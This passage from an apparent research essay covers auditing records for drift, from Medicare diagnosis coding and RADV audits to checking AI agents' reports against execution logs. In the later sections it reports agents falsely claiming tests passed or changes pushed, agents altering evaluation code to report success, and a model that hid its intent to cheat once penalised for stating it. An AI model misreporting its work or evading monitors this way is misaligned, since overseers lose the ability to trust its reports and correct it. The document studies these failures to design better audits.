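| Code for low platelet count | 106 | 150 |
| Platelet marker | 187 | 264 |

Kidney failure codes rose by 70% while the marker for kidney failure fell. Platelet codes rose by about 40%, but the platelet marker also rose, as one would expect from a true change.

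Among patients who met the kidney marker, the share with a code rose from 59% to 88%, so the records became more complete. Among patients with a code, the share who met the marker fell from 65% to 42%, so hospitals were evidently coding milder cases. That could be overstatement, but the researchers chose a strict marker, and a patient with a smaller rise in creatinine may still have kidney damage. Whether the codes for milder cases are false depends on how the disease is defined, as with the mildly low sodium discussed earlier.

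The same data give an estimate of drift. Stays with a code for any organ failure rose from 575 to 885 per 10,000, while stays with any marker rose from 896 to 952, or 6%. If recording habits had not changed since 2005, stays with a code would also have risen 6%, to 611. The remaining 274 of the 310 additional stays per 10,000, or 88%, are drift, provided that the milder cases the markers miss increased no faster than the severe ones.

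Death rates provide another check. The death rate of patients with a code fell from 17.9% to 14.7%, but it stayed at about 14% among patients who met a marker. The fall is therefore more likely to reflect milder cases joining the coded group than better care.

An investigator without laboratory results can check diagnosis codes against treatments, as when comparing anaemia codes with transfusions. This works only for illnesses with a specific treatment, and only while doctors keep treating them the same way. In Boston, codes for respiratory failure rose while long spells on a ventilator became slightly rarer, but some of that divergence could be because doctors took equally ill patients off ventilators sooner. Laboratory results have a similar weakness, because they exist only for patients who were tested.

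### People who change payment systems

Researchers who have diagnosis records from both traditional Medicare and private plans can track how risk scores change for people who switch to a private plan and for people who stay in traditional Medicare. If scores rise by 12% for those who switch and 4% for those who stay, the extra 8 percentage points probably come from how the plans code diagnoses, since joining a private plan doesn't make anyone sicker.

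*Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* (Chang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares the diagnoses that private plans recorded for 128,455 people who switched to private plans in 2019. The study grouped these people by their 2018 risk scores, which private plans had not influenced, then compared plans in the same area on the diagnoses they recorded for similar people. In Los Angeles County, the adjusted share of people recorded as having complicated diabetes ranged from 13% to 18% across plans. The researchers combined thousands of these local comparisons into a national ranking of 427 plan contracts, using a model that can rank contracts even when some were never compared directly.

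Members of the contracts with the most intensive coding also received fewer of the treatments that matched their diagnoses. This supports the ranking, but a plan that skimps on care would look the same as one that records illnesses its members don't have.

The method fails if people choose a plan because they expect an illness that their records don't yet show, since a new diagnosis after the move would then be a true change. People who switch are also a minority. In the study, they had somewhat lower risk scores than people already in private plans, and *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage* warns that findings about them may not apply to other members. Half of the contracts had 49 or fewer such people in the data, so the rank of any one contract is uncertain. A ranking can show which plans to look at first, but not how much drift there is.

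### Jumps at a price threshold or a date

German hospitals receive much more for a newborn whose weight is below one of eight thresholds. *Buying efficiency* describes how Jürges and Köberlein compared the weights that hospitals reported with the distribution they would expect without a financial incentive. True birth weights vary smoothly, so about as many babies should weigh slightly less than a threshold as slightly more. If hospitals report 60 babies just below a threshold and 30 just above, when 45 are expected on each side, staff have probably recorded about 15 babies as lighter than they were. According to *Drivers and effects of DRG coding abuse based on hot cheese model*, this manipulation became more common after Germany began paying for newborn care by diagnosis-related group (DRG).

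Hospitals weigh every baby, so fuller recording can't explain the excess. This is therefore one of the few methods that can identify overstatement without anyone opening a chart. But it works only where payment changes in steps along a continuous scale, and it finds only the records that someone moved across a step. Rounding can also produce a similar pattern. For example, an American auditor could look for too many office visits of exactly 30 minutes, the minimum for level 4, but doctors who estimate their time would round to half an hour anyway.

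An investigator can also look for a jump in the records on the date a hospital installed an AI tool. This requires the exact date and, preferably, similar hospitals without the tool for comparison. *Varying Estimates of Sepsis among Adults Presenting to US Emergency Departments* found that severe sepsis, as defined by one common set of codes, rose just when the country switched to a new coding system. A hospital that had installed an AI coding tool that month could easily have blamed the tool. Under a narrower set of sepsis codes, the rise was threefold over seven years and began before the switch. A tool that staff adopt gradually may produce no jump.

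### Reports against execution logs

The most direct way to check an AI agent's report is to compare it with the execution log. In the file-review experiment by Smyth and colleagues, a program used the log to determine which files the agent had touched, so no model had to judge that.

This comparison fails if the log is incomplete. Agent software may store subagents' sessions separately, and an auditor who overlooks them will wrongly conclude that the agent claimed work it didn't do. A log can also make shallow work look complete. In 17.8% of the runs in which the agent touched every file, it had read less than half of the lines.

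Logs settle claims about actions better than claims about results. Among the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted from agents' final messages, 63% concerned actions and 32% results. One agent reported that it had pushed its changes to a shared server, but its log contained no such command. Another reported that all tests passed, though it had only searched the test files and never run them. If it had run them, the auditor would also have needed the output to check whether they passed, and passing tests may still not establish what the report claims. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported a list with "infinite scroll", but finding the error required reading the code, which loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button.

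In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators need logs even if they score only the finished work. An agent may pass a test by copying the answer from a project's later history, or fail because the evaluator left out a tool. They examined logs from 13 models on a test in which agents act as airline customer service staff, and found errors in 25 of the test's 50 tasks. Excluding those tasks raised the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

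Both percentages correspond to about ten tasks, so the models had reliably solved almost none of the flawed ones. This fits the conclusion that the tasks were at fault, not the models. However, the search began with tasks that nearly every model failed, so it was better suited to finding errors that lowered scores than errors that raised them.

In response to objections, the paper also argues that writing better tests isn't enough, because nobody can foresee every shortcut an agent will find. It adds that how an agent succeeds matters, because a test is supposed to predict behaviour elsewhere and a lucky shortcut may not work again. The log analysis supports this, since two models with similar scores differed about fourfold in how often a customer could talk them into breaking the airline's policy.

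The hardest objection is that reading long logs requires AI judges, which also make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues respond that recognising a specified behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the task, and they recommend checking the judge's verdicts against human ones. That check is essential because some judges do badly even at recognising specified behaviours.

### What a random sample can estimate

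People can rarely check every record, but they can check a random sample. Yang and colleagues, for example, found an unfaithful claim in 162 of their 435 randomly sampled reports. If *p* is the share found and *n* the size of the sample, the usual 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here that gives 37.2% plus or minus 4.5 points, or 32.7% to 41.8%. If researchers drew many such samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for annotators' mistakes, claims they couldn't resolve, or developers who keep their sessions private.

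Measuring drift takes two samples, each with its own error. Suppose a later sample found unfaithful claims in 130 of 435 reports, or 29.9%. The fall of 7.4 points would have an interval from about 1 to 14 points, so the improvement would probably be real, but its size would be very uncertain.

A sample of suspicious cases gives a very different number. The federal health department's inspector general has audited private Medicare plans in several ways:

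| How the auditors chose the diagnoses | Share the medical records did not support |
|---|---|
| All payment diagnoses of 200 sampled members of one plan | 362 of 1,222 (30%) |
| Types of diagnosis with a high risk of error, at several plans | About 70% |
| Acute stroke on a doctor's claim, with no hospital record of a stroke | 97 of 97 |

The 30% comes from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Diagnosis Codes*, the 70% from its *Toolkit to help decrease improper payments in Medicare Advantage*, and the stroke figure from a separate audit it conducted. The 70% and the stroke figure do not mean that most diagnoses are false, because the auditors looked where they expected errors.

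A sample of suspicious records can't be used to estimate the overall error rate because it contains no information about the other records. Suppose a plan submits 10,000 diagnoses, and an auditor flags 500 as suspicious and finds that 350 of them (70%) are false. The overall rate is about 4.5% if 1% of the other 9,500 are false and 22.5% if 20% are, but the audit result is the same either way. The rate among flagged cases can also rise over time just because auditors get better at choosing them.

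The auditor can fix this by also drawing a random sample from the unflagged diagnoses. If 10 out of 200 are false, about 475 of the 9,500 unflagged diagnoses are probably false, which brings the total to about 825, or 8.3% of all diagnoses. An auditor can also randomly sample a suspicious category to produce an estimate for that category. Mondaq's *OIG focuses on prevention in new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment report* reports that the inspector general estimated $462 million in potential overpayments for the unconfirmed strokes in 2021.

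Errors in the same person's records may also be related. The 1,222 diagnoses in the table came from 200 people, about six each, and one careless doctor could account for several of a person's errors. Treating the diagnoses as 1,222 independent cases would make the confidence interval too narrow, so the auditor should calculate it from the variation between people.

### How well AI checkers do

Because checking claims by hand is slow, Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a checker that runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It takes an agent's full report and the record of the work up to that point, picks out the checkable claims, and looks for evidence on each one. It then labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, with an excerpt and a reason. Its instructions draw on the researchers' categories of false claims. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only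 whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

| Result on 2,356 claims | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught (recall) | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct (precision) | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for unfaithful claims and the F1 for faithful ones. FaithDetector's macro-F1 was about 13 points higher than the plain prompt's (95% interval 9.7 to 15.5). Macro-F1 slightly overstates how well both methods perform, because most claims were faithful and those were easier to label. On unfaithful claims alone, F1 was 88.9% for FaithDetector and 67.9% for the plain prompt.

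So the instructions mattered a great deal, even with the same model and the same evidence. The experiment can't show which part helped, since FaithDetector had both the categories and a fixed procedure. The categories and the test reports also came from the same public collection of sessions, so FaithDetector may do worse on sessions from other sources. Some of its false alarms arose because it applied a stricter standard than the annotators. For example, it rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file because nothing in the record confirmed the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file.

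Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had much less success using a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge whether an agent's log supported claims that simple matching rules could not settle. They then coded 99 of those claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts.

| | Judge accepted the claim | Judge flagged the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, by hand coding | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| Unsupported, by hand coding | 37 | 26 | 63 |

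The judge accepted 37 of the 63 unsupported claims and rejected 7 of the 36 supported ones, so its errors mostly favoured the agent. The researchers drew no conclusions from the judge's overall count of unsupported claims.

### Correcting for a checker's errors

If an auditor knows a checker's error rates, the formula for imperfect tests introduced earlier can correct its count. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for AI judges. Here *r* is the share of claims that the judge flags, *s* the share of unsupported claims that it flags, and *f* the share of supported claims that it flags. From the table, *s* is 26/63, or 0.413, and *f* is 7/36, or 0.194. If the judge flags 30% of claims, the corrected share is

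p = (r − f) / (s − f) = (0.300 − 0.194) / (0.413 − 0.194) ≈ 0.48

So about 48% of the claims would be unsupported, not 30%. With FaithDetector's error rates, the same 30% would correct only to 33%.

The 48% estimate is very unreliable. Even if the 99 claims were a random sample, the uncertainty in *s* and *f* alone would give an interval of roughly 8% to 89%. Dividing by *s* − *f* (Youden's J), which is only about 0.22, multiplies every error in the numerator by 4.6.

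The sample was also not random. The researchers stratified it by the judge's verdict, which distorts *s* and *f* because they chose how many flagged and accepted claims to include. The rates within each verdict are safer to use. Of the 33 flagged claims, 26 were unsupported, as were 37 of the 66 accepted ones. If the judge flags 30% of all the claims it checks, the estimate becomes 0.30 × 26/33 + 0.70 × 37/66, or about 63%. This estimate applies only to the hard-to-match claims the sample came from. A different agent with a different rate of false claims would need a new sample.

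Reusing a checker's error rates for a new agent can make drift appear where there is none. Suppose 30% of claims are false for both the old and the new version of an agent, and the checker wrongly flags 5% of true claims. It catches 80% of the old version's false claims but only 60% of the new version's, which are subtler. The share of claims it flags then falls from 27.5% to 21.5%. Correcting the new figure with the old error rates gives an estimate of 22% false claims, although the true rate is still 30%.

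This problem appears in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), where James Fiedler (not the Brookings economist cited earlier) compared two models' answers to biology questions. One judge had a J of 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. A correction that used the same error rates for both models could confidently rank the less accurate one higher. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before trusting any corrected comparison.

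The method works much better with a good checker. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar. The classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for a J of 0.84. To get a confidence interval, the study redrew the set of papers and the classifier's error rates at random 10,000 times and repeated the correction each time. This accounts for the classifier's errors and for the tendency of comments on the same paper to resemble each other. The correction still gives an impossible negative share when the classifier flags a smaller share of pairs than its false alarm rate, here 3.2%.

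### Why a checker may share the author's errors

A checker that reads only an agent's report can detect a contradiction or an implausible number, but it has no other evidence to compare the report with. If the report falsely states that all tests passed, the text looks the same as it would if they had, so the checker can judge the claim only by its tone.

Tone can mislead even a checker that has more to read. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer service agents that claimed success when the database showed otherwise, for example by announcing a refund that was never recorded. Five AI judges read the conversations. None rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one more than 65% of the time, even with the full task specification, and guessing would give 50%. The best result came after removing the agent's closing message, which suggests that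 its confident wording had misled the judge. The judges were older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and FaithDetector shows that a newer model can do far better with suitable instructions.

A simple program that counted words and phrases beat the judges. It found 72% of the false successes by flagging 10% of the conversations, while the best judge found 13%. But half of its alarms were false, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. An agent could also learn to avoid the wording the program looks for.

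Using the same model as author and checker adds the risk that both will miss the same errors. If a model misses a flawed step in a proof because it has memorized the standard version, a second copy will probably miss it too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) graded models against another model's answers, so the judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider.

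Switching to another provider's model may not be enough. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of judge tended to be wrong on the same cases.

Adding more checkers has the same limit. If three checkers each miss 20% of false claims, all three will miss only 0.8% when their errors are independent, but 20% when they miss the same claims. In the second case, their agreement will be falsely reassuring. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that comparing models can't detect errors they consistently share, because their answers don't contradict each other. The best protection is to leave less to the model's judgement, as Smyth and colleagues did when they had a Claude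 model judge reports by other Claude models.

### Ranking the methods by independence from the author

The table lists the evidence by how much the record's author influences it, from least to most. For medical records, "author" here means the hospital, practice or plan.

| Method | What comes from the author |
|---|---|
| Measuring again: examining patients, rerunning an agent's tests, reading the database it was supposed to change | Nothing, if the author can't interfere with the measurement |
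| Comparing an agent's report with a protected execution log | The actions in the log, but not the log's account of them |
| Comparing diagnoses with laboratory values, treatments or deaths | Decisions about whom to test and treat |
| Following people who change payment systems | The later diagnoses, but not the earlier ones |
| Re-abstraction of charts | Most of the chart, but not the new codes |
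| Looking for jumps at a threshold or date | All the recorded data, but not the price rule or the date |
| Giving a checker only the report | Everything the checker reads |

An AI checker is only as independent as the evidence it reads, so it should be grouped with other audits that use the same evidence. FaithDetector belongs with audits of execution logs, and a model that checks billing codes against a scribe's note belongs with re-abstraction.

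## Which audit designs correct drift

Anyone who designs an audit has to decide which records to select, who picks and pays the auditor, what evidence the auditor sees, what penalty the records' author faces for a bad finding, and whether the findings change later payments or training. Three programmes made these choices very differently. Medicare's recovery audits check hospital claims. Its risk adjustment data validation (RADV) audits check the diagnoses that private plans submit. The third is an experiment with pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India.

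| Choice | Recovery audits | RADV | Gujarat experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records drawn | Claims that an algorithm flags | Members with a high predicted overpayment | All plants in the programme, with random re-checks |
| Auditor's pay | A commission on corrected payments | Medicare runs the audit | A fixed fee from a central pool |
| Evidence | The hospital's documentation | Medical records that the plan selects | New measurements of pollution |
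| Cost of a bad finding | Repayment | Repayment, perhaps for the whole contract | Possible action by the regulator |
| Later use of findings | No change in prices | No change in prices | Auditors' pay came to depend on accuracy |

### Recovery audits

In 2011 Medicare told four private firms, each covering its own region, to start checking whether hospital stays had been necessary. An algorithm flagged a claim, a nurse or coder read the hospital's documentation, and the firm demanded the money back if it found an overpayment. That year, 57% of these manual reviews found nothing wrong, 37% found an overpayment and 6% found an underpayment. The firm kept 9% to 12.5% of the amount it corrected. The hospital owed no penalty beyond repayment.

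Some of the firms that audited hospitals for Medicare audited far more than others. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) compared hospitals within 100 miles of a border between two firms' regions. Where the share of admissions audited in 2011 was one percentage point higher, admissions had fallen by about 2% by 2012, relative to hospitals across the border. They stayed lower even after Medicare cut back the audits.

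Each additional percentage point of auditing cost Medicare about $88,000 per hospital by 2015. It brought in $232,000 in reclaimed payments, but total savings were $2.08 million because hospitals had stopped admitting some patients. Medicare saved about $24 for every dollar it spent, and would have saved $29 if it had kept all the money it demanded. Counting only the reclaimed payments would have put the return at about $2.60 per dollar.

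To test whether fewer admissions harmed patients, Shi used a 2013 rule that exempted stays spanning two midnights from these audits. Emergency patients who arrived just after midnight were less likely to reach a second midnight than those who arrived just before, so admitting them carried a greater risk of an audit. Florida hospitals admitted fewer of the after-midnight patients, up to 25% fewer among those of middling severity. These patients were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. The data did not include deaths, so this is good but incomplete evidence that the admissions hospitals avoided were unnecessary.

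Hospitals spent $178 to $218 on administration for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Most of this was a one-time cost in 2011, and some of it probably paid for software that checks whether an admission meets the insurer's rules. Hospitals also contested the audits, and by mid-2014, 800,000 appeals were waiting for administrative judges, according to Shi's appendix to *Monitoring for Waste* (2023). Medicare paused nearly all the audits that year, even though they saved far more than they cost, and offered hospitals 68% of the disputed money if they dropped their appeals.

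These results don't transfer directly to coding, because the audits Shi studied mainly tested whether a patient needed a hospital bed. The deterrent is also stronger for admissions, because a hospital can lose the full payment for a rejected stay after it has already paid for the care. When an auditor rejects one secondary diagnosis, the hospital loses only the extra money, which cost it almost nothing to obtain. At the programme's peak, the firms audited 4% of admissions. In the small model of the previous sections, a 4% chance of repayment with no further penalty would reduce inflation by only 4%.

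### Audits of hospitals with electronic records

The closest precedent for AI documentation is the arrival of electronic records. In *Do Electronic Health Record Systems Increase Medicare Reimbursements?*, Ganju, Atasoy and Pavlou (2022) studied computerised order entry, a part of these systems that fills patients' charts from default templates and lets doctors copy text from earlier charts, including those of other patients. They estimate that hospitals reported more severe illness after adopting it, which raised Medicare payments by $1 billion a year, and that recovery audits reduced this effect.

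*Health Insurance and the Role of Health IT Systems*, a set of slides by Ganju (2019), presents an earlier version of the analysis in more detail. It covers Arizona, Florida, Kentucky and Maryland from 2004 to 2013. Recovery audits reached Florida in 2005, Arizona in 2007, and Kentucky and Maryland only in 2010.

| | Change in the share of patients coded with a major complication after adoption |
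|---|---|
| Hospitals without recovery audits | Up 4.2 percentage points |
| Hospitals with recovery audits | Down 0.6 points, which could be chance |

In hospitals without audits, the share had not been rising faster in the years before adoption. It rose by 3 points in the year the hospitals adopted the software.

Ganju argues that if the software had only helped hospitals record true complications, the new codes would have survived an audit, and the rise would have appeared in audited hospitals too. This is a sensible test for overstatement, but it isn't conclusive, because a hospital that fears an audit may also drop valid codes to avoid the work of defending them.

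The result also calls for caution because the rise without audits shrinks from 4.2 points to 1.9 when the analysis allows each hospital its own trend over time. And since the audits began in whole states at once, four states provide only a few real comparisons. Anything else that changed in Florida in 2005 could be part of the result.

The published study also found that auditors who could recognise templates and copied text were the most effective. In the slides, these auditors reduced the effect of adoption by 2.5 points and the others by 1.2 points, but both estimates have standard errors of about a point, so the ranking is only suggestive. It is plausible, because an auditor who checks whether the chart mentions diabetes will accept a sentence the software inserted by default, while one who recognises the template will ask where the sentence came from.

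Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared 393 hospitals that had electronic records with 782 that still used paper, Healthcare Dive reported. Billing to Medicare rose at essentially the same rate in both groups, even among for-profit hospitals and others with the most reason to raise it, according to the University of Michigan's *Electronic health records don't increase Medicare fraud, study finds*. Adler-Milstein had expected this. In KFF Health News' *Study*, Jha recalls her view that hospitals had already got all the revenue they could from billing. One critic objected that the study covered only inpatients and should have looked at outpatient and emergency care.

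The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Ganju's slides also show no effect when the analysis pools all hospitals and ignores the audits. The rise appears only when hospitals with audits are separated from those without, so a national comparison without this separation could easily miss it. The studies also examined different systems, since a hospital can have electronic records without computerised order entry.

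A third study, *Shall we blame health IT for Medicare overpayments?* (2025), used the recovery auditors' findings. It found that hospitals with electronic records had about the same rate of overpayments as other hospitals but fewer underpayments, which points to fuller recording. But the auditors had chosen claims they suspected, so their findings don't represent all claims.

Together, these findings are moderate evidence that audits can restrain overstatement by documentation software. But the method that seemed to work best, searching for duplicated text, may not work on AI. Auditors can detect copied text because the same passage appears in several charts. A language model can word the same unsupported diagnosis differently every time, so a search for duplicates would miss it.

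### Audits of private plans' diagnoses

In a RADV audit, CMS selects members of a private plan, the plan sends their medical records, and coders check whether the records support each diagnosis that raised the payment. A plan may now send at most two records for each diagnosis category, and one valid record is enough, according to a memo from the acting head of CMS's audit group, *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits* (Ferraina, 2026). Like re-abstraction, a RADV audit can't catch an unsupported diagnosis that an AI scribe put into a signed note.

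These audits have been a weak threat so far, mainly because they are slow. The federal government estimates that payments for unsupported diagnoses total about $17 billion a year, but the last significant recovery under RADV was for 2007 payments. CMS's audits for 2011 to 2013 found overpayment rates of 5% to 8%, and in January 2026 the agency had still not begun to collect that money.

The amount CMS recovers depends largely on whether it can extrapolate the results of a sample to a whole contract. Suppose a contract has 40,000 members eligible for audit, and CMS audits 200 of them at random and finds an average overpayment of $600. If CMS recovers only the $120,000 overpaid for the sample, the plan keeps 99.5% of what it was overpaid. If CMS extrapolates, it multiplies $600 by 40,000 and demands $24 million.

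The average in a sample is uncertain, so a cautious auditor might demand only the lower end of a confidence interval. If overpayments have a standard deviation of $3,000, the lower end of a 90% interval is

600 − 1.645 × 3,000/√200 ≈ $251 per member

or about $10 million for the contract. With a sample of 35, the lower end falls below zero, and the auditor could demand nothing beyond the sample. Small samples save work, but they suit extrapolation only if overpayments are large or similar from member to member.

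In 2023 CMS issued a rule that allowed it to extrapolate. Becker's *Judge sides with Humana, tosses Medicare Advantage audit rule* explains that the rule also removed the "fee-for-service adjuster", an allowance for errors in traditional Medicare's records. Insurers wanted to keep the adjuster, and their argument is better than it may sound.

Suppose doctors in traditional Medicare record a condition in 100 patients, but 10 of them don't have it. If the condition adds $3,000 to the costs of each patient who has it, the 100 cost an average of $2,700 extra, and CMS sets the price of the diagnosis at $2,700. A plan with the same error rate receives $270,000 for 100 diagnoses, which covers the extra costs of the 90 patients who have the condition. If an audit removes the 10 false diagnoses, the plan keeps $243,000 and is $27,000 short. So insurers want CMS to recover payments only for errors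 above the rate in traditional Medicare.

But those records also leave out many true diagnoses, so the prices overpay plans that record more diagnoses. An adjuster that corrects for false entries but not missing ones favours the plans.

On September 25, 2025, a federal court in Texas vacated the rule in a case brought by the insurer Humana. The judge found that plans had relied on CMS's earlier position and could face enormous unforeseen costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *Court Vacates CMS’s 2023 Final Rule on RADV Audits*. Health Management Associates' *Tending the Embers* notes that the judge objected to how CMS had changed the rules and did not hold that extrapolation itself is illegal. For now, CMS is back to its 2012 standard, according to Milliman's *Federal court vacates 2023 rule CMS RADV audits*.

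The government appealed on November 21, 2025. Georgetown Law's case tracker, *Humana Inc. et al. v. Kennedy et al*, lists briefs up to May 27, 2026, but no decision.

While this dispute goes on, CMS is auditing far more plans. In May 2025 it announced that it would audit every eligible contract. That raises the number from about 60 a year to about 550, according to Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells software to health plans. CMS also set out to clear the backlog for 2018 to 2024. Each audit samples 35 to 200 members, depending mainly on the contract's size. CMS plans to use AI to help its coders, but human coders will make every decision that could lead to a repayment.

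For its audits of 2020 payments, CMS samples from the quarter of members whose risk scores its models predict an audit would reduce the most, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* (2026). This makes each audit more productive, but CMS can extrapolate the result only to similar high-risk members, not to everyone in the plan. Plans had until August 28, 2026 to send their records. CMS designed the audits to allow extrapolation, but in March it had not decided whether to extrapolate.

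Whether to extrapolate matters more than the number of audits. Without extrapolation, a large plan audited every year instead of occasionally still risks losing only the overpayments for 200 members per audit.

In two separate audits published in September 2026, the inspector general found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years to one Humana plan and one UnitedHealthcare plan, as reported in *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026).

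### Why these audits can't correct fuller recording

Even a perfect RADV audit would remove only unsupported diagnoses. In the earlier example, a plan with 1,000 patients recorded 80 cases of a disease and received $412,500, when the payer had meant to pay $300,000.

If 40 of the 80 diagnoses are false, the audit removes them and the payment falls to exactly $300,000. If all 80 are true, the auditor correctly reports an error rate of zero and removes nothing, but the payer still overpays by $112,500.

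Correcting for fuller recording requires changing the price, as the flat deduction and the V28 risk model do. Audits could help set that price if CMS had the same coders review a random sample of traditional Medicare charts, under the same rules, and count the true diagnoses that nobody had billed. The review would show how incomplete the records used to set prices are, but it would be expensive.

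### Who picks and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from outside health care. Gujarat requires its most polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing a client. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with 473 factories and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

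For a randomly chosen half of the plants, they changed three things at once:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random selection of plants soon afterwards and measured the same pollutants again. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched.

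Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest people.

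The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the regulator mainly punished extreme violations.

Duflo and colleagues can't say which of the changes caused the improvement, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Copying only the cheapest one would be a mistake. Random assignment without re-checks, for example, would make auditors independent of their clients but give them no reason to measure carefully.

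Medicare's recovery auditors earn a commission on corrections, so they gain from finding errors. A fixed fee removes that bias, as well as the bias of Gujarat's old auditors, who gained from finding no errors.

The fall in pollution has no counterpart in medical coding, because honest coding doesn't make patients healthier. There may be a counterpart for AI agents, because an agent that can no longer get full marks by falsely reporting a complete review can still get them by reading the files.

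### Applying the lessons to AI

None of these programmes dealt with AI. Researchers have tested some of the corresponding measures on AI systems, but others are only inferences from the evidence on people.

| Measure | What researchers have tested | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the audio and first draft of a clinical note | No test of whether it makes notes more accurate | Privacy and reviewers' time |
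| Keep execution logs where the agent can't alter them | Logs expose false reports, but nobody has shown that they deter them | Storage and secure access |
| Link every claim to its evidence | Checkers do better when they look for evidence, but the effect on authors is unknown | Longer reports |
| Check at random | Tested on pollution auditors as part of a package | Repeating some of the work |
| Reward honest reporting separately | Tested on a large language model, with a modest gain | Extra training and a reliable judge |

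**Audio and first drafts.** A 2024 analysis at Texas Oncology found that documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per encounter, according to DHI's *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026). With audio of the visits, a reviewer could sort the additional diagnoses into those that came up in the conversation, those the software carried over from old notes, and those with no visible source. Comparing the software's first draft with the signed note would show which diagnoses the doctor added.

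At a typical quality for compressed speech, a recording of a 20-minute visit takes up about 5 megabytes, so a million of them would fit on one large hard drive. Privacy is a harder problem than storage, since patients may speak less freely if they know that a stranger could listen later. A clinic could limit the intrusion by holding every recording for 30 days, drawing a small random sample after the doctor has signed the notes, and deleting the rest. The sample is drawn after signing because a doctor who knew in advance which visits the auditor would hear could take more care with those.

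**Logs.** An audit often needs more than a list of the agent's commands. Kirgis and colleagues recommend also logging the agent's instructions, its tools and their results, its final submission, and the grader's input, scoring rules and decision. These records are often in different places because one organisation develops the test, another the agent's software, and a third the model. Kirgis and colleagues argue that analysing logs costs far less than running more evaluations. They also cite cases in which agents altered the evaluation code so that it reported success, which is a good reason to store logs where the agent has no permission to write.

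**Claims tied to evidence.** In a letter to CMS, the American Hospital Association (2026) proposed that AI medical coding tools keep an audit trail of the clinical evidence behind each code they recommend. An AI agent could similarly cite a log entry by number for each claim in its report. If it writes that all tests passed, the entry should contain the test command and its output. A simple program can confirm that the entry exists, so a person or a model only has to judge whether it supports the claim.

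A link can still point to evidence about something else, such as an older version of the program. Links alone also don't reveal omissions. For a file review, the user could require a table with a row for every file, each with a link to where the agent read it. A row without a link would show the gap. This would be easy to test with the existing file-review tasks.

**Random checks.** In the earlier training example, a report that admits a failed test gets 4 points out of 10 and one that leaves it out gets 8. Suppose the grader compares a random share *a* of the reports with the log and gives −10 to any report that hid a failure. Hiding it then earns an average of

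8(1 − a) − 10a = 8 − 18a

which is less than 4 once the grader checks more than 22% of reports. If a hidden failure scored zero instead of −10, the grader would have to check more than half. A checker that misses some false reports has to check more of them. At a catch rate of 87%, 22% becomes 26%.

A model trained on audit findings might learn to fool the checker instead of becoming honest. In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* that when they penalised a model for writing down its intention to cheat, it often kept cheating but stopped writing the intention down. Training on an audit's findings can therefore make that audit unreliable. A developer can guard against this by keeping some checks out of training and using them only to measure.

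**Separate rewards for honesty.** OpenAI has also tested a way for a model to admit cutting corners without reducing its reward for the answer. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues, December 2025) describes a test in which a version of GPT-5 answered a request and then wrote a confession about whether it had followed its instructions. A judge scored the confession only for honesty, and that score did not affect the reward for the answer.

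Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. The share of misbehaviour it failed to confess depends on how often it misbehaved. That share would be about one in nine if it misbehaved in 40% of cases, and nearly half if it misbehaved in 10%. Training made the confessions only modestly more honest. A model also can't confess to something it hasn't noticed, such as a file it skipped.

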